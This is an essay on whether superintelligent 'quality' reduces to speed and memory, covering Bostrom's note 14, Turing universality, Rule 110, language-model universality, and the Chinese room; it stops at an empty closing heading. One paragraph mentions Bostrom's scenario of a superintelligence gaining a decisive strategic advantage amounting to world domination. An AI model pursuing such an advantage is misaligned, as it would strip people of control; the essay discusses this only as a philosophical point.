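# Whether differences in the quality of minds reduce to speed, memory and time

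## Bostrom's claim about quality and the terms of the dispute

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general areas of thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, gave the idea its best-known treatment in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how such machines might arise and what might follow. In its third chapter he distinguishes three ways a mind could outdo ours: it could run faster, consist of a great many minds working together, or think better.

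Bostrom holds that a mind of higher quality could solve problems that faster or more numerous minds of lower quality would never solve in practice. The main reply, from the theory of computation, is that a person with a pencil, enough paper and the right instructions can carry out any computation, so a better mind seems to differ from an ordinary one only in speed and memory. Bostrom grants a version of this reply in an endnote but keeps his claim.

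### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", and by "much" he means something like several powers of ten. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a brain detailed enough to think as it does, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At 1,000,000 times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day (eight hours at that speed equals a little over 900 years of nonstop work). Bostrom thinks a millionfold speed-up is physically possible, since transistors switch more than a million times as often as neurons fire and light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals.

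Bostrom raises two complications in his notes. Nobody knows how long a human-like mind can work on something before it goes mad or falls into a rut. A mind with a fixed number of neurons also has a fixed memory, so past some point it must forget one thing for each new thing it learns. Writing things down would help with the second problem, and the argument from computation relies heavily on this kind of external memory.

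A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, vastly exceeds that of any present system. Firms, scientific communities and humankind are already collective intelligences, but they are not superintelligences because the definition uses present performance as its baseline. Bostrom illustrates the idea with MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If at least one in every 10 billion people is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has at least 700,000 of them alive at once. Collectives do best on work that people can split into parts, pursue in parallel and check separately.

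*Superintelligence 5*, the October 2014 instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, compares collective superintelligence with speed superintelligence. A person running ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. A collective also needs a task that can be divided, and it spends more effort on communication. The post tentatively concludes that a comparable speed superintelligence could do at least as well at anything a collective can do, with diversity of knowledge as a possible exception.

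One participant doubted that adding more minds helps much. Using four lists of significant advances, he calculated that the number of advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Others answered that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, and one of them pointed out that the known facts fit several explanations. The first participant posted his count in a comment without the data, so it is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that 700,000 Einsteins would achieve 700,000 times as much as one.

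The dispute concerns quality superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". The reading group's summary can obscure the speed requirement, because it describes a system that need not be better or faster than people at the things people can already do. Bostrom's definition allows a system that is only as fast as a human mind, but not a slower one.

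Bostrom concedes that "qualitatively smarter" is unclear, because nobody has met a mind above the human range, and offers two comparisons to clarify it. The first is with other animals. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours. Chimpanzees and dolphins don't acquire our abilities even under intensive training, and ants lack them despite living in large, well-ordered societies. Small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many of these abilities in full. He infers that specific features of the human brain explain a good part of the difference, and that computing power and group size don't explain it. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above us as we are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

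The hunter-gatherer example is the weak point of this argument. Bostrom admits in a note that even an isolated band may have inherited its language and tools from a much larger population, and its ancestors form a kind of collective too. According to a comment on *Superintelligence 5*, the bands might be just as capable as they are if people merely had an unusual ability to accumulate knowledge from one another. That would weaken the inference that individual humans think better than other animals. But it would not remove the difference in kind, because this ability, which other animals lack, is itself a feature of the brain.

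Bostrom's second comparison is with people who have narrow deficits. Someone with congenital amusia cannot hum or recognise a simple tune, yet performs normally in most other respects. Ordinary talents therefore depend on specialised circuitry as well as on general processing power. Bostrom suggests that there may also be talents of great practical use that no human has, but that a system with no more computing power than a human brain could have. If we gained a set of mental modules as valuable as those behind complex language, he writes, we would become superintelligent. This is the closest he comes to describing quality as something other than an amount of computing.

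### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom compares the three forms of superintelligence by their direct reach, which is what a mind can do with its own thinking, and their indirect reach, which is what it can do if it can also build other minds or tools to do the thinking. The three have equal indirect reach because any of them could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. Present-day humanity has the same indirect reach if people can eventually build some form of superintelligence, although we would need longer to get there than any of the three would.

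The three forms are harder to rank by direct reach, and Bostrom doubts that a definite order exists. The ranking depends largely on the speed of the fast mind and the quality of the better one. Other things equal, speed suits tasks with a long series of steps that must be done in order, while collectives suit tasks that can be divided or that need many perspectives. He calls quality the most capable form "in some vague sense", because it could solve problems that are "for all practical purposes" beyond the direct reach of the other two.

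A paragraph later, Bostrom makes a weaker claim. He writes that there might be problems that a quality superintelligence could solve, "and perhaps" a speed superintelligence too, but that a loosely integrated collective could not solve without first raising its own intelligence. The two claims differ on the point in dispute, which is whether speed can substitute for quality. His best-known illustration supports only the weaker claim. A solitary genius can write *In Search of Lost Time*, and he doubts that an office building full of hacks could produce its equal. This compares quality with numbers of people, so it leaves open what one hack could do with a million years.

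Bostrom can describe these problems only in general terms. They would have many interdependent parts and no intermediate steps that anyone could verify separately, so nobody could solve them piece by piece. They might also demand new concepts or frameworks too deep or too complicated for present-day people "to discover or use effectively". (The argument from computation bears differently on failing to discover a framework and failing to use one.) He suggests some art, some strategy, some scientific breakthroughs, and perhaps the old problems of philosophy as examples. He gives no specific problem that he can show to be of this kind, and remarks in a note that we may be unable to conceive of such tasks. That may be true, but it makes the claim hard to test.

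### Turing machines and universality

The reply to Bostrom rests on work that the British mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936. Turing described what is now called a Turing machine, an abstract device with an unlimited tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol. The machine reads one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. Its current state and the symbol it reads determine which symbol it writes, which way it moves, and which state it enters next. The machine's program is a finite table of these rules.

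The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a machine table for adding two whole numbers. The tape holds each number as a row of 1s, with one more 1 than the number so that even zero is written with a 1, and a single 0 separates the two rows.

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | does not arise | write 0, move right, go to state 2 |
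| 2 | write 1, move right, go to state 3 | keep 1, move right, stay in state 2 |
| 3 | keep 0, move right, go to state 4 | keep 1, move left, stay in state 3 |
| 4 | does not arise | write 0, move right, stop |

To add 1 and 1, the tape starts as 11011 with the machine on the leftmost 1. In state 1 it erases that 1. In state 2 it moves right to the gap and fills it. In state 3 it moves back to the left end, and in state 4 it erases one more 1. Three 1s remain, which stand for 2. This takes eight steps, or 2*n* + 6 when the first number is *n*, so adding any number to a million takes about two million steps. A patient person could follow the table with a pencil without knowing that it adds.

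This table does only one job, but Turing also designed a universal machine that can do the job of any other. Its tape holds the other machine's rule table, written as a string of letters, next to a running record of that machine's tape, position and state. The universal machine finds the rule that matches the latest entry in the record, copies that entry with the change the rule prescribes, and repeats the process with the new entry. It only needs to find, compare, copy and erase letters.

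Computational universality, or Turing completeness, is the property of any system that can run every program a Turing machine can run, given enough time and memory. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing wrote that, "considerations of speed apart", nobody needs to design a new machine for each new computing process, because one digital computer with adequate storage and a suitable program can do them all. He explained what a digital computer is by comparing it with a human one, a clerk who follows fixed rules from a book, has no authority to depart from them, and has unlimited paper. The paper serves as memory, and Turing calculated that a hundred sheets, each with fifty lines of thirty digits, have about as many possible states as three of the Manchester computers of the day put together.

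The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached independently, is our assurance that Turing machines leave no computation out. Under the thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that an effective method can compute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a method is effective in this technical sense if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, produces its result in finitely many steps when the person following it makes no error, requires no equipment beyond paper and pencil, and demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

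Turing argued for the thesis by analysing what a person does when computing. The person uses finitely many kinds of symbol, sees a limited number of squares at once, and passes through finitely many relevant states of mind. A machine can match each of these. The logician Kurt Gödel had no doubt that Turing's analysis of mechanical procedure was correct. But he objected that the mind "is not static, but constantly developing", which Turing had ignored, and that its distinguishable states might therefore grow without limit.

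According to the thesis, a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can compute by rote. The reply to Bostrom also depends on the converse, that a person can carry out whatever a Turing machine can. The converse is easy to establish because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a machine's program is itself an effective method that a human being can work through. Neither claim establishes the separate assumption that a superior mind's thinking is a computation in this sense.

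Both halves are also idealised. A Turing machine has unlimited tape and time by definition, but some computable functions might need more memory than could be built from all the atoms in the universe. A universal machine also cannot solve every problem. Turing and Church both proved that no effective method can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is provable.

### Bostrom's note 14

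Bostrom claims that quality superintelligence could solve problems beyond the direct reach of the other two forms. In note 14, attached to that claim, he begins with the Church-Turing thesis, which he states as the claim that a Turing machine can compute every computable function. He argues that all three forms of superintelligence could simulate a Turing machine if they had unlimited memory and time, so they are computationally equivalent "by this formal criterion". He adds that an average human with unlimited scrap paper and time could also implement a Turing machine, and so is equivalent by the same criterion.

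Bostrom concedes this much without reservation. His concern, however, is what the different systems can achieve "in practice, with finite memory and in reasonable time". He argues that their efficiency then differs so much that distinctions are easy to make. His example is a person with an IQ of 85, a score that roughly five people in six exceed. Somebody could teach this person, and conceivably even a gifted and docile chimpanzee, to implement a Turing machine. Yet for all practical purposes the person is "presumably incapable" of independently developing general relativity or of winning a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics.

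The explanation and the example don't quite match. "Efficiency" suggests a difference of amount, where both minds reach the same result but one takes much longer. But it is far from obvious that the person in the example would reach general relativity at any speed unless somebody supplied the program. Bostrom doesn't say whether he means that such a mind would take longer or that it would never get there. In a note to the next chapter, he adds that the line between speed and quality is blurred anyway for artificial intelligence that does not imitate the brain.

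The reading group took the note in its stronger sense. *Superintelligence 5* paraphrases it as saying that humans can *solve* all computable problems because they can carry out the steps of a Turing machine, very slowly. A quality superintelligence would then seem to be just radically faster than a human, and the post's readers were asked whether it differs from a speed superintelligence at all. Bostrom grants only that a person could implement the machine, that is, carry out its steps, and the example of general relativity suggests that he does not count this as being able to solve the problem.

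### The question at issue

The dispute therefore depends on what "in practice" means. If it means only that the lesser mind would take too long, then quality reduces to speed and memory, and a large enough speed-up would make up for any shortfall. If it also covers failures that no speed-up would fix, such as never finding the right program to run, then Bostrom has conceded nothing that his claim needs.

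The answer affects what to expect as machines improve. A participant in *Superintelligence 5* pointed out that steady gains in speed shorten the time for each task steadily, whereas steady gains in quality can make the time for some tasks drop suddenly. He thought this difference was important for judging whether machines could go quickly from human-level ability to something far beyond it. The answer also affects what people could hope to do about a superior mind. If the gap is only in speed and memory, people could close it with faster hardware, more patience and better records, and could at least estimate how much of each they would need.

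The concession may weaken Bostrom's case less than it appears to. His larger concern in the book is with contests in which one side might gain a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead great enough to achieve complete world domination. A slower mind that needed a billion years of pencil work to match the leader's plan would still lose such a contest. That part of his case holds even if quality reduces to speed, as long as the slower side cannot get the speed-up it needs in time.

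## The argument that quality is only speed and memory

The reduction argument starts from Bostrom's concession in note 14 and concludes that a better mind is only a faster one with more memory:

1. A person with paper can execute any program.
2. Whatever a superior mind does is a computation, so some program produces the same outputs.
3. A person could therefore produce those outputs too, given enough time and paper.
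4. Two minds that can produce the same outputs differ only in the time and memory they need.

Premise 3 follows from premises 1 and 2, so a critic has to dispute one of the other three. If all the premises hold, a quality superintelligence is just a speed superintelligence with a bigger memory.

### Egan's notebook and the limits of working memory

The science fiction writer Greg Egan gave one of the strongest versions of the argument in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). He said his 1988 Amiga 500 could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. The iMac was faster and had more memory, but both computers were Turing complete. Egan suspected that something similar is true of minds. He believed that if we met aliens whose civilisation was a billion years old, we could understand whatever they told us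 "given enough patience, and a very large notebook". His claim goes further than premise 3 because it covers what people could understand as well as the outputs they could produce.

Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company Google DeepMind, holds a similar view. In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, he describes the brain as a biological approximation to a Turing machine, which could in theory learn anything computable. He had already argued this in a public quarrel with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks that human intelligence only looks general. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis wrote that a general system can learn anything computable given enough time and memory "(and data)". The addition of data matters because a person who executes a superior mind's program also needs everything that mind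 has seen, written out on paper. Claiming that a system can learn anything computable is also stronger than claiming that it can execute any program, since a universal machine can run every program but can't necessarily find the right one for a task.

An obvious objection to Egan is that some ideas are too large for a person to hold in mind. Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for only four or five chunks of information. People who defend the reduction argument in online forums answer that pen and paper remove this limit. They say a person can write a large concept down and work through it piece by piece, so a patient person with enough paper can grasp any concept that some other agent can.

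*Superintelligence 5* partly accepts this argument. Its organiser wrote that if working memory is like a sheet of paper to one side, people more or less have a larger working memory already. But working memory may also involve actively combining ideas. One participant suggested that if the brain tries every ordering of the ideas it holds, the work grows with the factorial of their number. Five ideas have 120 orderings and nine have 362,880, about 3,000 times as many. A reader of *Interview with Greg Egan* similarly objected that understanding a complex relationship means modelling many of its parts at once.

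A person with paper can still try the orderings one at a time. At ten seconds per ordering, trying them all would take 20 minutes for five ideas and 42 days without sleep for nine. So paper does let a person make up for limited memory by taking more time, as the argument requires. But the extra time depends on how many ideas the person must consider together, so a larger working memory is not equivalent to any fixed gain in speed.

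### The human clerk behind Turing's machine

The claim that a person can execute any program is the safest part of the argument, because Turing modelled his machine on a person. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) compared a man computing a number to a machine with only finitely many internal conditions. The machine's tape is "the analogue of paper", on which it makes erasable rough notes to assist its memory. Turing justified these definitions by the fact that human memory is necessarily limited. So the machine has almost nothing that a person lacks, and a person who knows the rules can do whatever it does.

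The exceptions are four idealisations:

- The clerk never runs out of paper. Strictly speaking, then, no actual person or computer is universal.
- The clerk never runs out of time. Someone who performed one step a second for eighty years without sleeping would complete about 2.5 billion steps, roughly the number of clock ticks in one second of a laptop processor.
- The clerk never makes a mistake, or catches every mistake before it spreads.
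- Somebody has already supplied the program.

The first two are the "unlimited memory and time" that Bostrom sets aside when he turns to what systems can achieve in practice. The other two, an error rate and the lack of a program, fit his phrase less neatly because neither is an amount of time.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, divide any general-purpose computer into a directive, a processor and a memory. When a person computes by hand, the book of instructions is the directive, the paper is the memory and the person is the processor. Premise 1 therefore implies rather little about people's own abilities. If the book contains the program of a superior mind, most of what makes that mind superior is in the book.

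### Whether every mind is a computation

The Church-Turing thesis covers only methods that a person can follow by rote, so it can't establish premise 2. Defenders need the physical Church-Turing thesis, the stronger claim that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. If that is true, and a mind is a physical process, then some program reproduces what the mind does. Lewandowski and colleagues then argue that anyone who accepts that a computer can reason, however they define reasoning, must accept that every universal Turing machine can too.

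The physical thesis is a conjecture about nature, not a theorem. Hassabis is sympathetic to it but says only that "maybe in the limit" a classical computer could simulate or learn most natural systems. Quantum physics is less of a threat to the thesis than it may seem, because as far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one. The simulation is sometimes enormously slower, but the reduction argument allows unlimited time.

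The physical thesis is unnecessary for the machines that most concern Bostrom. A superintelligence that runs on a digital computer is a program, so premise 2 is true of it. If it receives messages from the world or draws random numbers, somebody could record these and give them to the clerk. Doubts about whether minds are computable therefore matter only for brains and for machines that work on some unfamiliar principle.

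The best-known doubter is the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, whose case in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that for any consistent set of rules for proving statements about whole numbers, if the rules cover enough arithmetic, one can construct a true statement that they cannot prove. Penrose holds that if a mathematician's reasoning consisted of following such rules, the mathematician could inspect them and see that the statement those rules cannot prove is true. He concludes that mathematical insight is not a computation, and he looks for its source in undiscovered physics.

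The usual reply is that Gödel's statement is true only if the rules are consistent. A mathematician whose brain followed some vast set of rules might be unable to tell whether they were consistent, or even to find out what they were. I think this reply succeeds, but it shows only that Penrose's argument leaves open whether the mind is computable.

Wiedermann (2012), in *A computability argument against superintelligence*, rejects premise 2 on different grounds. He models minds as non-uniform evolving systems that interact with their surroundings. A non-uniform system's program may change over time, and no computable rule need determine the changes. Gödel similarly objected that Turing had ignored the mind's constant development. Non-uniform evolving systems can do more than any Turing machine, and Wiedermann finds an infinite hierarchy of them, some at the human level and some above it.

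Wiedermann places the upper bound for human-level intelligence at a class of problems called Σ₂. These are questions of the form "is there an *x* such that, for every *y*, a certain checkable condition holds?" One example is whether a given program runs forever on every input larger than some number. No Turing machine can answer that correctly for all programs. The difficulty of some problems in the class grows faster than any computable function, so he argues that even exponential growth in computing power would not make a system superintelligent.

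Wiedermann's model includes real differences of kind between minds, which the reduction argument denies. But the model gives an upper bound on what minds could do if their surroundings or their own evolution supplied them with uncomputable information. It is not evidence that any person has ever solved an uncomputable problem. Neither Penrose's view nor Wiedermann's gives Bostrom much support, either. If Penrose is right, a digital computer lacks something that human mathematicians have, and if Wiedermann is right, more computing power won't produce a superintelligence.

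### Universal systems that can do very little

Premise 4 is the weakest part of the argument. Some very simple systems are universal, which undermines part of the premise's appeal: the idea that universality is a rare achievement, so any two minds that have it must be near equals.

A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1, that all change together at each step. In the simplest kind, a cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 256 possible rules. This is Rule 110:

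| Left, centre and right cells now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre cell next | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, read as a binary number, is 110. A single 1 among 0s becomes 11, then 111, then 1101, then 11111, and the pattern keeps growing to the left. The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that this rule can perform universal computation, and Cook proved it in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. The user puts the program into the starting row and runs it by applying the eight cases repeatedly. Wolfram Science's *The Significance of Universality in Rule 110* contrasts this with the earlier intuition that a universal system needs complicated rules, and concludes that the threshold of universality seems "remarkably easy to reach".

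Rule 110 can run any program that a person with paper or a superintelligent computer can run. Nobody would infer from this that the three differ in intelligence only because of their speed and memory. A reader of *Interview with Greg Egan* made the same point about earthworms, which have neurons and sensors as we do, so by Egan's reasoning they should in theory be able to understand us. The worm is a less certain example than Rule 110 because nobody knows how to give it a program.

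Lewandowski and colleagues provide a more recent example using a language model, which repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text and adds it to the end. They converted a small universal Turing machine, with 15 states and two symbols, into 1,857 rules that each read two symbols and add one or two new ones to the end of the text. They then found a fixed prompt under which one of Meta's Llama 4 models followed all 1,857 rules correctly. The model is therefore universal if it has unlimited text to work on.

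They next tried untrained models, whose settings were random. Those above a certain size could also follow all 1,857 rules. The researchers kept each model fixed but trained a codebook to translate the machine's symbols into inputs for the model and its outputs back into symbols. This makes the result a little less surprising than it sounds, because the search for a codebook served a purpose that a prompt served for the trained model.

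Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves a language model's *programmability*, the ease of finding a prompt that makes it do what somebody wants, without increasing what it can compute. They infer that a trained model's failure at planning or arithmetic doesn't reveal an inherent computational limit, because some prompt would have produced the right computation. By the same reasoning, nothing inherent stops the person in Bostrom's example from producing general relativity, since some set of instructions would lead there. This is true, but it is equally true of the untrained model and of Rule 110, so it doesn't help us judge who is likely to succeed.

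The dispute between Hassabis and LeCun runs into the same problem. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun co-wrote, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) doubt that brains are even approximately Turing complete. They add that even if brains are, finite memory, time and attention leave people able to handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". The sliver is certainly tiny, since there are about 10³⁰⁸ ways to assign a yes or a no to every string of just ten binary digits. But this count applies to every finite mind, including a superintelligent one, so it does not show that a better mind would have a noticeably larger sliver.

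Goldfeder and colleagues say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because ordinary computers play far better. According to The Decoder, LeCun's explanation is that people explore the tree of possible moves too slowly and have too little memory for it. We would expect an explanation in terms of speed and memory if the reduction argument were right.

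But speed and memory don't explain every difference in chess. A reader of *Interview with Greg Egan* pointed out that Rybka and Chessmaster, two chess programs of the time, ran on the same hardware, yet Rybka was about 400 points stronger on the Elo scale that ranks players. A player with that lead should score about ten points in every eleven games. The programs differed in how they used the same processor and memory.

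### The uniform speed-up test

A defender of premise 4 can reply that Chessmaster would have matched Rybka's moves if given more time. Perhaps it would, but the premise is ambiguous. It may mean only that one mind needs more time or memory than the other to reach the same result. That is close to true by definition, because any difference in method, talent or insight will show up as a difference in the time taken. Or it may mean that the better mind is a sped-up copy of the lesser one, perhaps with more memory. Bostrom's quality superintelligence would reduce to the other forms only if the premise is true in this second sense.

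Neither Bostrom nor the critics quoted above offer a way to tell these apart, but his definition of speed superintelligence suggests a simple one. Let P_A(task, *t*) stand for how well mind A does on a task in time *t*, for example its chance of having the right answer by then. Minds A and B differ only in speed if there is a single number *k* such that

P_A(task, *t*) = P_B(task, *kt*)

for every task and every length of time. If *k* is 10, then B can do in ten hours whatever A can do in one, and this must hold for sums, sonnets and physics alike.

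The test is fair only under two conditions. It should time thinking but not waiting, because a faster mind can't speed up the outside world. Participants in *Superintelligence 5* noted that a farmer who thinks ten times faster still gets one summer a year, and that a brilliant drug developer must still wait years to see what a drug does to patients. Both minds should also have the same facts and as much paper as they want. Even then, a difference in working memory could make *k* vary from task to task, as it did with the five ideas and the nine. So if two minds fail the test, they differ in something besides speed, which could still be memory.

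Suppose that B performs one simple step a second and A performs ten. Their working memories are the same size. They face three tasks.

| Task | Mind B | Mind A | *k* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add up 36,000 digits | 10 hours | 1 hour | 10 |
| Find the one repeated name in a list of 10,000 | up to 19 months | about 4 hours | about 3,500 |
| Prove a general fact about dominoes | never | a few minutes | none |

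Both minds add the digits in the same way, so only their speed matters. With the names, B compares every name with every other, which can take almost 50 million comparisons. A sorts the list and then looks for neighbours that match, which takes about 143,000. The gap widens as the list grows, and for a million names B can need about 24,000 times as many comparisons as A. No single speed-up would make B perform like A on both tasks. If B ran 350 times faster, it would match A on the names but would add up the digits in about ten seconds, while A still needed an hour.

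The domino task starts from a square board with an even number of squares along each side, coloured like a chessboard, with two opposite corners removed. The minds have to prove that dominoes can't cover such a board exactly, whatever its size. B tries every arrangement on the smallest board, then on the next, and never finishes because there is always a larger board. A notices that each domino covers one black square and one white one, but the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves unequal numbers of black and white squares. B scores zero however long it runs, so no value of *k* can make its scores match A's.

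A defender could point out that B would succeed with a better procedure. Someone could teach B to sort, which would lower *k* for the list of names to 10, or give B a program that writes out every possible proof in order until it reaches the right one. But this gives B a program it did not have, which is one of the idealisations behind premise 1. The example shows that two minds can differ in more than speed and memory, but it can't show how often real minds do, because both minds are invented.

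The participant in *Superintelligence 5* who contrasted steady gains from speed with sudden gains from quality was drawing much the same distinction. His example was an approximation algorithm, a procedure that finds a good answer to a hard problem without guaranteeing the best one. If the algorithm runs 10% faster, every problem takes correspondingly less time. If its guarantee improves, most problems take as long as before, but a few suddenly become easy. Suppose the task is to split a network into two groups so that the number of links between them is within 15% of the maximum. If the algorithm guarantees only a result within 20%, its user may have little choice but to run a huge search. An algorithm that guarantees a result within 14% solves the task outright, so the time needed drops suddenly. In terms of the test, only the first improvement multiplies every time by the same factor.

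Another participant replied that speed and quality are hard to separate in practice. A better search method looks like a gain in speed, but someone who uses it to search possible designs or theorems may seem to have become a better thinker. Making fewer errors looks like a gain in quality, but an experimenter can sometimes do so just by running more trials. These cases show that extra time can produce some kinds of quality, but not that it produces every kind at the same rate, as a single *k* would require.

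The first participant thought that machine learning raised the question. Newer systems gave better answers than older ones, but it was unclear how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from faster computers, combined with researchers' reluctance to tune methods that still needed a great deal of computing power. The second explanation fitted what he knew of the field in 2014, and he noted that the two explanations would lead to very different forecasts.

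## Whether executing a mind by hand means understanding what it knows

If a person can carry out any program, they can carry out the program of a mind far better than their own. Under the reduction argument, the results count as the person's achievement. Whether they should depends on who does the thinking when a person works through the program by hand.

### Einstein's brain in a book

*The Mind's I* (Hofstadter and Dennett, 1981), a collection of stories and essays about the mind, includes a dialogue by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called *A Conversation with Einstein's Brain*. The dialogue describes a book that records the state of Albert Einstein's brain. A reader can choose a question and work out by hand how the recorded brain would respond, which gives the answer Einstein would have given. The speakers, Achilles and the Tortoise, discuss whether such a book is alive.

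A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so someone who worked out the new state of one neuron every second by hand would take about 2,700 years to update them all once. One second of Einstein's thinking would require many such rounds.

The example fits Bostrom's note 14 closely. Suppose his person with an IQ of 85 has unlimited time to simulate Einstein's brain by hand, using a record of it from 1907, when Einstein began work on general relativity, and of everything Einstein went on to read and hear. The theory would eventually appear on the scrap paper in the person's handwriting. But it would be strange to say that the person had developed it, since they might not even know that it was about gravity.

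### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle used a similar case to argue that running a program is never enough for understanding. He discussed software that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, receives it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the computer could answer as a person would, although the answer isn't in the story. Searle was arguing against the view, which he called strong AI, that a computer with the right program literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand it.

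Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He also has rules in English for matching the symbols by shape alone and for passing certain symbols back out. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches "a script" (background information of the kind Schank's program used), "a story" and "questions". They call the symbols he returns "answers" and the rules "the program". Eventually his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories equally well, in the ordinary way.

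Searle's Chinese and English answers look equally good to an outsider, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. He concludes that a computer running the same program understands nothing, because it has nothing that he doesn't have in the room.

Searle's conclusion about computers is the controversial part of his argument, and the reduction argument can be tested without it. In the room, Searle does what any person can do, according to the reduction argument's first premise. He himself doesn't learn what happens in the stories by doing it, which is all that matters here, and his best-known critics agree that he doesn't.

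### The systems reply

Critics at Berkeley answered that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. They agree that he doesn't understand the story but argue that the whole system does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the objection is that the example focuses our attention on the wrong agent.

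Searle answers by imagining that he memorises the rules and the symbols, leaves the room and does every step in his head. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. He infers that the system can't understand it either, because the system is a part of him.

This inference is doubtful. A modern computer can run a program that imitates an Amiga 500, and the imitated Amiga can open files that the computer's own software can't read. So part of a system can have an ability that the rest of the system lacks. Some of Searle's critics similarly say that the man who memorises the rules contains one subsystem that understands English and another that understands Chinese.

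Searle replies that the English and Chinese subsystems are nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But this describes what the English speaker knows about the Chinese symbols, and the dispute is over whether the Chinese subsystem knows more. Searle also objects that the systems reply would imply that his stomach understands, since it too processes information in some sense. The comparison is weak, because a person could get sensible answers about hamburgers from a stomach only by supplying the answers themselves.

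Searle's critics also propose a case closer to Einstein's book, a program that simulates the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by replacing the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, until the Chinese answers come out. He finds it absurd that the man, the pipes or the two together understand Chinese. He argues that a simulation copies the pattern of firings but not the brain's causal power to produce thoughts about things. On this view, carrying out the instructions in Einstein's book would not create a mind that understands physics.

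Hofstadter and Dennett disagree with Searle in their commentary on his article. They think that a thinking machine would get its causal powers from its design and programs, not from its material, and that people would recognise these powers by talking to it and listening carefully. They also distinguish simulation, which is almost always approximate, from emulation, which is "in a deep sense exact". The reduction argument relies on exact copying, so Searle's usual comparison with rough models doesn't refute it. But exact copying guarantees only the same output, so Searle could accept that every answer would match Einstein's and still deny that anyone had understood the question.

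### Hosting a mind and having its abilities

Here, a person hosts a mind by carrying out the steps of its program, but has that mind's abilities only if they can use them in their own thinking. Searle illustrates the difference with a man who memorises a program for answering questions in Chinese. If someone asks him in Chinese whether a character in a story ate the hamburger, he answers correctly, but if they ask him in English what the story was about, he has no idea.

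The dispute over the Chinese room therefore leaves the reduction argument with a dilemma. If the systems reply is right, the person, paper and program together understand. But the person contributes only labour, which water pipes or another clerk could supply equally well, so the superior quality is in the program and the person merely hosts a better mind. If Searle is right, nothing in the room understands. Einstein and the book's reader then give the same answers, but only Einstein understands them. More time and paper would not remove that difference, so the argument's fourth premise would be false as a claim about understanding.

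Chess shows the same thing without requiring a theory of understanding. A clerk who carries out the program Chessmaster by hand, and later Rybka with the same number of steps per move, will play far better chess with Rybka, even though the clerk's mind and supply of paper haven't changed. If another careful clerk takes over, the standard of play stays the same. The improvement comes from the program, so it isn't evidence of the clerk's talent.

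The uniform speed-up test can mislead here unless it is clear what is being compared. A clerk who executes a superior mind's program step by step will do every task more slowly than that mind by roughly the same factor *k*, so the clerk with the program passes the test. We should expect this, because the clerk is acting as a slow processor for the superior mind's own program. Bostrom's claim requires comparing the superior mind with a person who works without its program, and hand execution provides no information about that comparison.

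A defender might answer that the person could study the program, or use it to produce explanations and learn from those. This does sometimes work. The mind that would have tried domino arrangements forever could follow the proof about black and white squares in a minute once somebody explained it. But the person then gains the ability by learning, and executing the program only provides material to learn from. Egan's claim that we could understand anything the aliens told us therefore also needs an assumption about what people can learn. The physicist David Deutsch, who holds that people can understand anything that can be understood, defends that assumption on separate grounds.

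### Block's lookup table

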